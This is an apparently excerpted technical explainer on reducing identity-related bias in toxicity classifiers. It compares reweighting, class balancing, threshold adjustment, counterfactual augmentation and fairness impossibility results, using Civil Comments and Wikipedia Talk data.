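Much of the accuracy lost under group-class balance can come from balancing the classes at a fixed threshold rather than from equalizing error rates across groups. Group-class balance equalizes error rates but lowers accuracy by 8.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Independence weighting also equalizes them and lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. The other 8.2 points are lost because group-class balance treats toxic comments as if they made up half of the data while the threshold stays at 0.5. Class balance alone lowers accuracy by 7.9 points and widens the false-positive gap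 from 2.2 to 10.1 points.

Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in biographies labelled with 28 professions. Conditional balance of men and women reduced the gap from 16.0 to 9.7 points and accuracy from 82.3% to 79.4%. Group-class balance reduced the gap to 7.4 points, but accuracy fell to 74.7%. Only group-class balance also gives every profession equal weight, which may explain much of the extra loss in accuracy, though its sensitivity to very small cells may also contribute.

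Measures that don't depend on a threshold avoid this confusion. In the invented example, the AUC within each group is 0.92 under every scheme, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves their order unchanged. The schemes change only comparisons between groups. BPSN AUC, the probability that a toxic background comment scores higher than a harmless identity comment, rises from 0.87 after ordinary training to 0.92 after either group-class balance or independence weighting. BNSP AUC, which compares toxic identity comments with harmless background ones, falls from 0.96 to 0.92.

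### Adjusting the threshold after balancing

In the example, a classifier trained with group-class balance makes the same decisions at a threshold of 0.887 as one trained with independence weighting at 0.5. Its false positive rate becomes 2.1%, its false negative rate becomes 51%, and its accuracy returns to 92.3%. The new threshold equals the share of harmless comments in the data, 88.7%, because the common shift of 2.06 is the logarithm of the ratio of harmless to toxic comments.

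*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for converting a change in class balance into a change in threshold. To make a classifier that decides at 0.5 behave like one that decides at a probability p, a developer multiplies the weight of the negative examples, here the harmless comments, by p / (1 − p). Class balance reduces their weight to 0.128 relative to toxic comments, which corresponds to p = 0.113. For an ideal classifier, training with class balance and flagging at 0.5 is therefore the same as ordinary training and flagging every comment with at least an 11.3% chance of toxicity.

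That low threshold is sensible if missing a toxic comment is about 7.8 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, because the expected harms of flagging and not flagging a comment are then equal at 11.3%. A site that sees the two errors this way should be willing to accept the lower accuracy. But the figure of 7.8 comes from how many toxic comments happened to be in the dataset, and few developers would arrive at it by thinking about harm. Elkan advised training on the data as they are, then making decisions from the estimated probabilities and the actual harm of each kind of error.

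A site can also correct the scores themselves. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker multiply each label's probability by its real share, divide by its share in training, and rescale the results to add up to 1. They tested this on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, the same network was right 90.1% of the time without the correction and 94.0% with it.

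The correction requires knowing what share of the site's comments are toxic, which may differ from the share in any public dataset. Saerens and colleagues showed how to estimate this share without labels. Their method starts with the share in the training data, uses it to correct the scores, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In the same test, the method estimated a share of 14.7% when the true share was 10%, but accuracy still reached 93.6%.

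Both Elkan's rule and this correction assume that toxic comments on the site look like toxic comments in the training data, and likewise for harmless ones. If people on the site use different insults, a shift in the scores explains only part of the error. Neural networks also often give unreliable probabilities. For this reason, *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the shift by an adjustable factor chosen on held-out data. A developer would be wise to do the same, using held-out comments with a realistic toxic share, instead of relying on exactly 0.887.

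Balancing the classes would be worthwhile, even if it required a new threshold, if it improved a model's ability to rank comments. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained medical risk models on ten datasets after making the two classes equal in size. None of the three resampling methods they tested improved the AUC, which changed by between −0.002 and −0.01 on average. The researchers note that moving the threshold on a well-calibrated model can often produce the same gain in detected cases. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) is more favourable to one of those methods, SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. In two kinds of decision-tree model on five datasets, SMOTE's gains in ranking typically justified a small loss of calibration. Neither study used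 text, so they are only indirect evidence about toxicity classifiers.

Group-specific thresholds could also replace balancing identities. For an ideal classifier, independence weighting with one threshold of 0.5 gives the same decisions as ordinary training with a threshold of 0.61 for identity comments and 0.40 for the rest. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared such thresholds with methods that change the data or the training. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, with people grouped by race. Group-specific thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of inequality in error rates between groups.

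The result is limited evidence about toxicity classifiers because Cruz and Hardt did not test text, and the two data-changing methods in their comparison altered the input features instead of the weights of groups and labels. They suggest that thresholds did so well because models of census data probably come close to the best possible scores. A toxicity model that has not learned to distinguish abuse from description may be much further from those scores. Separate thresholds also require a site to detect identity mentions in every new comment, whereas balanced training needs identity labels only for the training data.

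### Where the ideal case breaks down

A text model can behave much as the calculation predicts if the group is easy to detect from the text and has no other connection with the label. Schrouff and colleagues created such a case by altering common words in Amazon reviews, so that "the" became "thexxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyy" in others. They made the alteration correlate with whether readers had found the review helpful, trained the language model BERT to predict helpfulness, and tested it on reviews without the correlation. The gap in error rates between the two kinds of review was 0.54 when they balanced the training data by label alone, and 0.06 when they balanced it jointly by label and alteration.

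Real identity groups differ in more than one marker, and comments about some of them may be harder to judge. Suppose toxic comments that mention an identity in the invented example are more veiled, so their average s is 1 instead of 2. With group-class balance, the false-positive and false-negative rates are then both 31% for identity comments and both 16% for background comments. With independence weighting, the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless identity comments and misses 94% of toxic ones, compared with 2.1% and 51% for background comments. It flags almost no identity comments because s is weaker evidence of toxicity in them and most comments are harmless.

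Changing the weights moves the cut-off within each group, which trades one kind of error for the other. But at any given false-positive rate, the classifier misses a larger share of toxic comments among the identity comments than among the background comments. A developer can therefore use weights to equalize either the false-positive rates or the false-negative rates, but equalizing both would require deliberately making the classifier worse on background comments. Lowering both error rates on the identity comments would take different data or a better model.

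If a model never learns context, balancing only exchanges false positives for false negatives. The word-adding classifier from the first section flags "I am a gay man" because most training comments with "gay" are toxic. Balancing comments with the word against comments without it can remove the weight on "gay", and the sentence then passes. But a comment that uses "gay" as an insult, with no other abusive word, passes too, because the model cannot distinguish the two uses. In the extreme case of a classifier whose only input is the identity, group-class balance gives every comment a score of 0.5. The groups then have equal error rates, but the classifier cannot separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

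Balancing may still help a more capable model learn the context. Liu and colleagues explain that networks tend to learn easy cues early and can rely on them until they have trained for long enough. A word like "gay" is an easy cue, while the difference between an insult and a description takes longer to learn. Once the weights remove the link between the word and the label, the word alone no longer reduces the loss, so learning from the surrounding words reduces it more. The derivation above does not capture this benefit, since an ideal classifier already uses the context.

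Training a large network for a long time can also make the weights ineffective. Menon and colleagues point out that a model with zero training loss remains optimal under any weights, because there is no loss for the weights to multiply. If a network has memorised the label of every training comment, raising the weight of some comments may not move its scores by 2.06 or by any other predictable amount. The shifts in the worked example apply to models that still have some training loss.

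### What unequal base rates rule out

Equal error rates have a consequence that more data and better models cannot remove unless the classifier becomes perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for a score. Applied to comments, they are:

- Among the comments with a given score in each group, the share that is toxic equals the score. This is calibration within groups.
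- Harmless comments have the same average score in each group.
- Toxic comments have the same average score in each group.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly. They also proved that the conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

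Balancing equalizes the base rates only in the weighted training data, so the theorem still applies on the site, where comments that mention an identity are toxic more often. In the worked example, independence weighting gives harmless comments the same average score across groups, and does the same for toxic comments, but the scores are no longer calibrated within groups. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a 61% chance of toxicity for an identity comment and 40% for a background comment. After group-class balance, the same score corresponds to 16% and 8%. Changing the threshold cannot make a score correspond to the same chance of toxicity in both groups, because the gap of 0.83 in log-odds remains at every score.

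Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a related conflict for yes-or-no decisions while studying software that predicts reoffending. It involves precision, the share of flagged comments that are actually toxic. With p as a group's base rate, and FPR and FNR as its false-positive and false-negative rates,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − precision) / precision] · (1 − FNR)

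If precision is the same in two groups with different base rates, their false-positive and false-negative rates cannot both be the same. After ordinary training in the worked example, 76% of flagged comments that mention an identity and 73% of flagged background comments are toxic. Independence weighting makes the error rates equal across the two groups, but precision becomes 82% for identity comments and 66% for background comments. A moderator reviewing flagged comments would then find that about one in six identity comments and one in three background comments are false alarms.

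Under both results, a developer can still equalise both error rates, as the worked example does with base rates of 16.4% and 7.9%, but cannot also keep precision equal or the scores calibrated in both groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) adds that false-negative rates and precision can both be equal if the false-positive rates differ. By Chouldechova's formula, with the Civil Comments base rates, the false-positive rate for comments that mention an identity would then have to be 2.3 times the rate for background comments.

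## Deciding which comments belong to a group

A developer must assign every training comment to a group before calculating any of these weights. For Civil Comments, raters made the assignments by picking from a list of identities (24 in the released data). Borkan and colleagues point out that a human reader can recognise "people who do not believe in any god" as a mention of atheists, which a search for the word "atheist" would miss. But according to TensorFlow, the raters did not see the comment each author was replying to. If someone answers a comment about Muslims with "They're all the same", a rater who sees only the reply cannot tell whom it is about.

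### From votes to groups

The dataset records the share of raters who saw each identity in a comment, so the developer has to choose a cut-off. Tencent Cloud's *Kaggle* (2019) reproduces a comment that begins "Continue to stand strong LGBT community". 80% of its raters marked a mention of gay or lesbian people, 60% marked one of bisexual people and 30% marked one of transgender people. The comment belongs to two groups if half of the raters must agree, but to three if one rater is enough.

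Two papers used different cut-offs on the same data. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, counted an identity if at least one rater had marked it, and 56% of the 405,130 training comments with identity labels mention an identity by this rule. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, required a majority. They found an identity in 61% of toxic comments and 40% of non-toxic ones, or about 42% of all comments. The stricter rule moves some 55,000 comments into the background, the group counted as mentioning no identity. By subtraction, roughly one in ten of these comments is toxic, compared with one in six where a majority marked an identity and one in fifteen where no rater did.

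The link between identity and toxicity is about equally strong under the majority rule and the one-rater rule, with an odds ratio of 2.3 to 2.4. The choice of rule matters more for group-class balance, because it changes how many comments fall into each combination of group and class. A toxic background comment gets a weight of about 5.6 under the majority rule and 8.3 under the one-rater rule.

The choice of identities also changes which comments count as background. The eight WILDS groups cover only 16 of the 24 identities, so in an experiment that uses those groups, a comment that mentions only Asian, Latino or disabled people counts as mentioning no identity.

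### Comments that nobody checked

The identity fields are blank for about 1.4 million of the 1.8 million training comments. Koh and colleagues left these comments out of WILDS. A developer who wants more data could fill the blanks with zeros, but that would make every unchecked comment a background comment. Using Reichert and colleagues' counts, the identity group would shrink from 56% of the data to 12.5%, so the weight that group balance gives its comments would rise from 0.90 to 3.99.

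Some of the unchecked comments mention identities, though nobody knows how many. The share is probably much lower than among the checked comments, where it is more than half. Reichert and colleagues describe the checked comments as randomly selected, but Jigsaw picked some of them with a model that looks for identity content. Even if only one in ten unchecked comments mentioned an identity, that would be 140,000 comments, not far short of the roughly 172,000 identified by majority vote among the checked ones. These comments would get the wrong weights. Under independence weighting, an unchecked toxic comment about Muslims would get a weight of 1.14 as a background comment instead of 0.53 as an identity comment.

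### Comments that mention several identities

Schäfer and colleagues quote a harmless comment from the dataset that mentions two groups: "ISIS has killed far more Muslims than Christians." Its weight depends heavily on how the developer handles the overlap. Suppose that a dataset of 1,000 comments contains the following (the counts are invented, but the toxic shares are close to the real ones):

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
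|---|---|---|
| Christians only | 180 | 20 |
| Muslims only | 60 | 20 |
| Both | 16 | 4 |
| Neither | 650 | 50 |

Group-class balance then gives these weights to a comment that mentions both religions:

| Grouping | Cells | Weight if non-toxic | Weight if toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any identity, yes or no | 4 | 0.98 | 5.7 |
| First identity found, checking for Christians first | 6 | 0.85 | 6.9 |
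| First identity found, checking for Muslims first | 6 | 2.19 | 6.9 |
| Overlapping groups | 6 | 3.04 | 13.9 |
| Every combination | 8 | 7.81 | 31.3 |

Independence weighting gives the harmless comment a weight between 1.02 and 1.19 under all of these groupings except overlapping groups, where the formula gives no single weight. The weight varies so little because it depends on a group's toxic share and not on its size.

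Assigning each comment to the first identity found, as Surana did, puts it in exactly one group, but the order in which the program checks for identities is arbitrary. If it checks for Christians before Muslims, the Muslim group loses every comment that mentions both.

Overlapping groups avoid that loss. With balanced sampling, the training program can draw a comment about both religions from either group's cell, so the comment's weight is the sum of its weights in the two cells. The balance is no longer exact, because comments drawn for one group also count towards the other. In the example, 52% of the weighted comments about Muslims are toxic instead of 50%.

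Reichert and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both used a single yes-or-no attribute, which keeps the cells large but corrects only the average skew across all identities. The table below gives the sizes of the WILDS test cells. Its last column applies the weights for group-class balance on this attribute, calculated from Idrissi and colleagues' training counts.

| Identity | Non-toxic | Toxic | Toxic share | Toxic share after balancing on any identity |
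|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15% | 48% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 14% | 45% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27% | 66% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9% | 35% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23% | 61% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 15% | 47% |
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 32% | 70% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28% | 67% |

Half of the comments in the identity group as a whole are now toxic, but a mention of Black people still predicts that a comment is toxic, and a mention of Christians still predicts that it is not. Independence weighting on the same attribute has the same limitation. It leaves 23% of the comments about Black people toxic and 6% of those about Christians, compared with 11% of all comments.

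Balancing on one identity alone can reduce accuracy for other groups. Koh and colleagues found that, among harmless comments, their classifier did worst on those about Black people, so they split the data by label and by whether a comment mentions Black people. Accuracy on comments about Black people improved slightly, but it fell for some other groups, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people.

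They also tried every combination of the eight identities and the label, each with two values, which makes 2⁹ = 512 cells. They used these cells for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which keeps raising the weight of the cells with the highest loss during training. The model performed about as well as those they trained with only two or four cells. One likely reason is that most of the cells are tiny. The two background cells hold 60% of the training comments, which leaves an average of 212 comments for each of the other 510 cells, and some combinations may never occur.

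### How specific a group should be

Schäfer and colleagues tested how finely to divide identities using a different technique, adversarial correction. While their BERT model learned to detect toxicity, extra layers predicted from its internal representation which identities a comment mentioned, and training altered the representation to make that prediction harder. They could apply this at three levels of detail: whether a comment mentions any identity, which category (such as religion), or which specific identity.

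To see how well the models handled new targets, Schäfer and colleagues trained them without any comments about religion and then tested them on comments about religion. They measured the F1 score for toxic comments, which combines precision with the share of toxic comments caught and is at most 1. The uncorrected model scored 0.57. Hiding the specific identity raised this to 0.59. Hiding whether there was any identity left it at 0.57 and lowered the score on all other comments from 0.65 to 0.58. They explain that the mere presence of a target helps a model recognise toxicity, so the model should not unlearn it.

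Each configuration was run only once, so the gain of 0.02 could be chance, though the loss of 0.07 is less likely to be. Balancing does not erase information from a model in this way, so the result is only indirect evidence against the yes-or-no attribute. But like the arithmetic above, it supports using specific identities, as long as there are enough comments about each.

### When cells get small

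Often there are not enough comments about an identity to make it a group of its own. Of the roughly 450,000 comments that raters checked for identities, only 2,499 mention transgender people, and about 530 of those are toxic. To have at least 500 test comments for every combination of identity and label, Koh and colleagues tripled the original test set and merged the rarer identities. They put transgender people in the LGBTQ group and Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist people in "other religions", and they left out mental illness. Merging can hide errors. Borkan and colleagues found false alarms on comments about Jewish people, which would be hard to see if a classifier did well on the rest of "other religions".

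Even 520 test comments give only a rough estimate of a classifier's accuracy on a group. Koh and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57.4% on 520 toxic comments about other religions, and the choice of test comments alone gives that figure a margin of error of about 4 points. With 50 comments, the margin would be 14 points.

When a group has few comments in one class, balancing gives those comments very large weights in training. Suppose a developer divides the 269,038 WILDS training comments into nine groups, and one group has only 180 harmless and 20 toxic comments. Group-class balance gives each harmless comment in that group a weight of about 83 and each toxic one about 747. If raters mislabelled one of the 20, the mistake counts as much as 747 comments of average weight. Balanced sampling has a similar problem, because it draws each of the 20 about 747 times per pass and a large network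 can memorise them. Discarding comments until every group has 20 of each class would leave only 360 in total.

Clipping the weights limits the damage but can undo the balancing. With a cap of 50, the value Surana used, both weights in this group drop to 50. Each toxic comment then counts as much as each harmless one, so the group stays 10% toxic while groups with weights below the cap become half toxic. By the calculation in the previous section, training raises the ideal classifier's scores for those other groups but not for this one. A single threshold would miss more of the abuse aimed at the rarest identity. A developer can avoid this by scaling down both weights while keeping their ratio, for instance to 50 for toxic comments and 5.6 for harmless ones.

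### Testing on pairs of identities

Each of the sixteen WILDS test cells combines one identity with one label. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added a cell for each combination of a label and a pair of identities, such as toxic comments that mention both women and Black people. The 28 pairs add 56 cells, for a total of 72. None of the methods had used pairs in training.

| Method | Worst of 16 cells | Worst of 72 cells |
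|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.2% | 52.8% |
| Class balance | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 63.0% |

The 72 cells include the original 16, so the worst accuracy could only fall or stay the same, and the gaps between methods are more informative. Group DRO's lead over class balance shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.1, and a lead that small could be chance because each figure has a standard error of 0.8 points. Class balance needs no identity labels, while group DRO needs them for every training comment. Group DRO's lead over ordinary training shrinks proportionally less, from 12.8 points to 10.2.

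Some of the drop may come from noise in the test. Koh and colleagues had warned that comments with several identities are too rare in this dataset for accurate estimates, and suggested generating test sentences from templates. If a classifier's true accuracy were 70% in every cell and each cell had 50 comments, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 59% with 16 cells and about 55% with 72. Averaging over five training runs, as the paper did, does not remove this effect because every run is tested on the same comments.

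### Filling in missing groups

Koh and colleagues suggested that developers could infer the groups of the unchecked comments, and considered identity mentions relatively easy to predict. Schäfer and colleagues' results support this only for broad groups. They trained a model to detect identities along with toxicity, and its F1 score was 0.93 for whether a comment mentions any identity, but averaged 0.86 for the five categories and only 0.38 for the 24 specific identities. Predicted labels may therefore be good enough for recording whether a comment mentions any identity, but poor for the rare identities that most need extra comments. A developer who labels comments with a large language model should check its labels against raters' labels separately for each identity.

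Word lists are cheaper, but building them automatically risks including words that don't identify the group. Schäfer and colleagues scored words by how strongly they are associated with the label "Muslim". "Islam" scored high, as expected (above 0.80), but "world" (0.71) and "Europe" (0.70) scored higher than "mosque" (0.65).

Errors in the group labels can weaken the correction. If the labels missed a fifth of the identity mentions in both toxic and harmless comments in the WILDS training data, the measured odds ratio would drop from 2.3 to 2.0. Independence weighting would then undercorrect, and the missed comments would get background weights. If the labels missed harmless mentions more often than toxic ones, the measured odds ratio could instead be too high.

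Some methods don't need group labels in training. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* proposes one that trains a second, very simple model to put more weight on comments that the classifier gets wrong. Because this model is so simple, it can pick out comments that share an obvious feature, such as a mention of a religion, but not scattered mislabelled ones. The method's two versions reached 68.7% and 68.9% in the worst of the 16 cells, close to group DRO, and 62.9% and 62.5% in the worst of the 72.

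These methods still used identity labels to choose among trained models. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, including Civil Comments, choosing models by average accuracy, without these labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer with a limited budget for raters should therefore have them label the validation comments first.

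## Adding or weighting comments to break the link between identity and toxicity

A developer can bring each identity's toxic share down to the overall level without making half the data toxic. They can either add harmless text about the identities that appear too often in toxic comments or change the weights of existing comments. Dixon and colleagues added text to the Wikipedia Talk page data, and Zhang and colleagues later compared weighting with Dixon and colleagues' results.

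### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues picked the terms with the most skewed frequencies from their list of 51 identity terms. They grouped the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and their networks were sensitive to length. For each term, they then added enough non-toxic passages in each range of lengths to match the balance of toxic and non-toxic comments in the whole dataset. Without the grouping, long passages could have balanced the totals while "gay" remained a strong sign of toxicity in short comments like "I am a gay man".

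The passages came from Wikipedia articles, which Dixon and colleagues assumed contain no toxic text. When they checked 1,000 passages, 99.5% were harmless. Harmless discussion comments with these terms would have been a closer match, but they are rare, which caused the problem in the first place.

The 4,620 added passages enlarged the dataset of 127,820 comments by 3.6%. According to the published frequencies, about 370 of the roughly 640 original comments containing "gay" were toxic. Lowering that share to 9.6%, the rate in the whole dataset, takes roughly 3,200 non-toxic additions, so most of the added passages probably contained the word. The additions reduce the toxic share of the whole dataset only from 9.6% to 9.3%, but they increase the number of training texts with "gay" about sixfold. They also show the word in new contexts, which weighting the existing comments cannot do.

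Adding any 4,620 harmless passages might have changed the model, for instance by teaching it that encyclopedic prose is never toxic. Dixon and colleagues therefore trained a control model with the same number of random article passages. They trained each version ten times and set each model's threshold where its false-positive and false-negative rates on ordinary comments were equal. Then they measured the gaps between terms on 77,000 sentences built from templates.

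| Measure | Ordinary training | Passages with identity terms added | Random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| Sum of false-positive differences | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| Sum of false-negative differences | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |

The passages with identity terms lowered the false-positive sum by 29% and the false-negative sum by 16%. The random passages lowered neither, so the improvement came from the harmless uses of the terms rather than from extra Wikipedia text.

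Zhang and colleagues reprint the sums for ordinary training and for the identity passages at exactly a tenth of these values, so the original sums almost certainly combine all ten runs. If so, the additions reduced the average gap between a term's false-positive rate and the overall rate from 14.8 to 10.6 percentage points. For false negatives, the gap fell from 7.3 to 6.1 points, so most of the unevenness remained in both.

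### What template sentences leave out

A harmless template reads "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and a toxic one reads "[identity] people are gross and universally terrible". Words like "gross" and "hate" make the toxic sentences easy to identify. A model that ignored identity terms could classify every such sentence correctly but would miss a real comment that uses "gay" as the insult. Real harmless comments are also harder to classify than the templates, because people quote slurs to condemn them and argue angrily about religion without abusing anyone.

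Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective on such sentences. Even its first version, known for false alarms on words like "gay" and "transgender", reliably ranked toxic sentences above harmless ones within every identity. The templates are therefore good for detecting that a model scores one identity higher than another, but they show little about how well it recognises abuse.

The test on ordinary comments does not provide this missing evidence. If "gay" is as common there as in the data overall, about 160 of the 31,866 test comments contain it, and a model could rank most of those badly with little effect on the AUC. Dixon and colleagues showed that their added comments did no visible harm to the model in general, but they did not measure how many real comments about each identity it got wrong before and after the additions.

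### Treating the skew as a sampling problem

Zhang and colleagues wanted the same correction without collecting new text. They imagined an ideal distribution of comments, Q, in which identity and toxicity are unrelated, and treated the actual dataset, P, as a biased sample from it. Let x be the text of a comment, y its label and z the identities it mentions, and let S = 1 mean that the comment made it into the dataset. They made four assumptions:

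1. P(x, y, z) = Q(x, y, z | S = 1). The dataset consists of the selected comments.
2. Q(y | z) = Q(y). In the ideal distribution, every identity has the same toxic share.
3. Q(S = 1 | x, y, z) = Q(S = 1 | y, z) > 0. A comment's chance of selection depends only on its label and identity, and is never zero.
4. P(z) = Q(z). Selection does not change how common each identity is.

Each comment gets the weight w = Q(y) / P(y | z), which is the independence weight if Q(y) is the label's actual share of the data. To see why this works, apply Bayes' theorem to the toxic share of one identity. With assumptions 1, 2 and 4,

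P(y | z) = Q(y) · Q(S = 1 | y, z) / Q(S = 1)

so the weight equals Q(S = 1) / Q(S = 1 | y, z). Assumptions 1 and 3 give a similar expression for the whole dataset:

P(x, y, z) = Q(x, y, z) · Q(S = 1 | y, z) / Q(S = 1)

Multiplying this by the weight leaves Q(x, y, z). Every comment then counts as much as it would in the ideal distribution, so the expected weighted loss on the dataset equals the expected unweighted loss under that distribution.

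For "gay" on the Talk pages, the model implies that toxic comments with the word were almost 13 times as likely to enter the dataset as harmless ones, although nobody collected the comments that way. Some of the skew may come from how researchers sampled the pages, but some surely comes from what people write there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal distribution describes a world without prejudice, and they regard the real one as a distorted reflection of it. The proof therefore concerns a classifier's loss in that ideal world. On a website where comments about some identities really are toxic more often, the same classifier may do worse than an ordinary one.

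The fourth assumption matters least. Zhang and colleagues show that if the text contains the identity terms, a model with unlimited data learns the same scores whether or not the assumption holds.

A developer has to estimate P(y | z), and counting works poorly when there are 50 terms and many comments contain several. Zhang and colleagues trained random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict the label from the identities in a comment and, for two of their three datasets, its length. Each forest made predictions only for comments it had not been trained on, so no comment's label influenced its own weight.

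The estimates removed most, but not all, of the skew in Civil Comments. Calculated from the published term frequencies and the overall toxic share of 8%, the toxic share of comments containing "gay" fell from about 29% to 9% after weighting. The share fell from 23% to 9% for "black" and from 22% to 11% for "white", stayed at about 10% for "American", and rose slightly for "blind", from 15% to 16%. Raters had not marked nationalities, and people often use "blind" figuratively, which may be why the weights did not correct the skew for these words.

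### Weighting compared with added text

Zhang and colleagues tested the weights on three datasets and averaged ten runs for each model. For the Talk pages, they compared their weights with the published results of Dixon and colleagues. For Civil Comments, they applied Dixon and colleagues' idea themselves, adding 15,249 comments from the Talk page data. The third dataset consists of 12,097 tweets, a quarter of them sexist. For the tweets, they compared the weights with gender swapping, which adds copies of tweets with gendered words swapped, such as "he" changed to "she".

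| Dataset and method | AUC, original test set | AUC, templates | False-positive equality difference | False-negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk pages, ordinary training | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
| Talk pages, added text | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
| Talk pages, weights | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
| Civil Comments, ordinary training | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
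| Civil Comments, added text | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| Civil Comments, weights | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |
| Tweets, ordinary training | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| Tweets, gender swapping | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Tweets, weights | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |

On the Talk pages, the weights did slightly better than the added text. They lowered the false-positive sum by 35% and the false-negative sum by 32%, and they required no new comments. Zhang and colleagues could not test whether the advantage was statistically significant, because they had only the published averages for the other method.

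Both methods nearly eliminated the false-positive differences on Civil Comments, which were concentrated in a few words. The ordinary model wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless template sentences, and its false-positive differences summed to 3.088 over 50 terms. With an average that low, the sum could be that high only if no more than about six terms were above the average. Zhang and colleagues name "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian" among the worst. The weighted model flagged 0.1% of harmless sentences. The improvement in false negatives was not statistically significant.

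The weights lowered the AUC on the original test set in all three datasets, most of all for the tweets. We would expect some loss, because that test set has the same skew as the training data and a model can score higher by exploiting it. For the other two datasets, the weights also removed any link between length and toxicity, which was presumably a useful clue.

Zhang and colleagues warn against judging a model by the equality differences alone. A classifier that gives every comment the same answer scores a perfect zero on both, so they also reported AUC. Gender swapping produced the smallest differences on the tweets, but its model was the worst of the three at ranking the template sentences. Even the best model's AUC, 0.686, was not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

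### Missed abuse in small groups

The weights did not increase false negatives on the templates, where the abuse is blatant, but they can when toxic cases are harder to recognise. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) applied independence weights to 3,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 cases each, with medical prediction in mind. In one condition, a group made up a fifth of the data and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. A logistic regression missed 30.7% of the group's positive cases without weighting and 36.8% with it. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

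The false-negative gap between the two groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from more misses in the small group and a quarter from fewer misses in the large one. With a decision tree, the groups had almost the same false-negative rate until weighting created a gap of 4.3 points.

The weights shift a group's log-odds by the log-odds of the overall base rate minus those of the group's own base rate. Small groups lose most because the larger group dominates the overall rate. The shift was −0.26 for the small group in the simulation. For Talk page comments with "gay" it would be −2.5, about ten times as large. The simulation can't replace a test on text, because its groups differed only in their base rates and a language model may learn context that makes up for the shift. But many identity groups in toxicity data are like the simulation's small group, with few comments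 and a high toxic share. Before adopting the weights, a developer should count the missed toxic comments about each identity on real data.

### When selection depends on wording

The third assumption, that selection depends only on label and identity, is the easiest to check against how people collect comments, and it rarely holds. Part of the Talk page data comes from users whom Wikipedia had blocked around that time, and their abuse may be cruder than other people's. The model that Jigsaw used to pick some of the Civil Comments for identity labels probably favoured comments with obvious identity words. Zhang and colleagues say they left out selection by topic or domain.

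Companies that build safety classifiers often deliberately select training text by its wording. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its moderation model. An earlier version of the model scored a large random sample of user text. Raters then labeled some texts picked at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5. In an experiment, this raised the share of hateful text from 0.17% to 3.09%, which greatly reduces the labeling needed to find hateful examples. However, harmless text about an identity is also more likely to enter the data if the earlier model gave it a high score for hate.

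The proof shows what goes wrong. If selection depends on the wording, the weighted data are no longer Q(x, y, z) but

Q(x, y, z) · Q(S = 1 | x, y, z) / Q(S = 1 | y, z)

A text that was three times as likely to be selected as the average text with the same label and identity still counts three times as much as it should. Each identity has the intended share of toxic texts, but the mix of texts within each label is still skewed. For example, hateful text that the earlier model scored low remains too rare. A developer who records each text's chance of selection can instead weight the text by the inverse of that chance, provided that every text had some chance of being selected. OpenAI's random portion would ensure this.

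### Swapping identities and writing new text

Counterfactual augmentation also gives each identity the same share of toxic comments. It copies each comment, swaps in a different identity and keeps the label. Gender swapping is the simplest form. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method requires stronger assumptions than weighting. The rest of the comment must be equally likely with any identity, which fails when "She gives birth" becomes "He gives birth", and the label must stay correct after the swap.

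Google used the method for its safety classifier, as Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *ShieldGemma*. A language model replaced identity terms in the training texts with others from the same category, and people removed the bad results. The new texts kept the old labels, though Zeng and colleagues concede that some may no longer fit. They did not report error rates by identity, so it is unclear how much the swaps helped.

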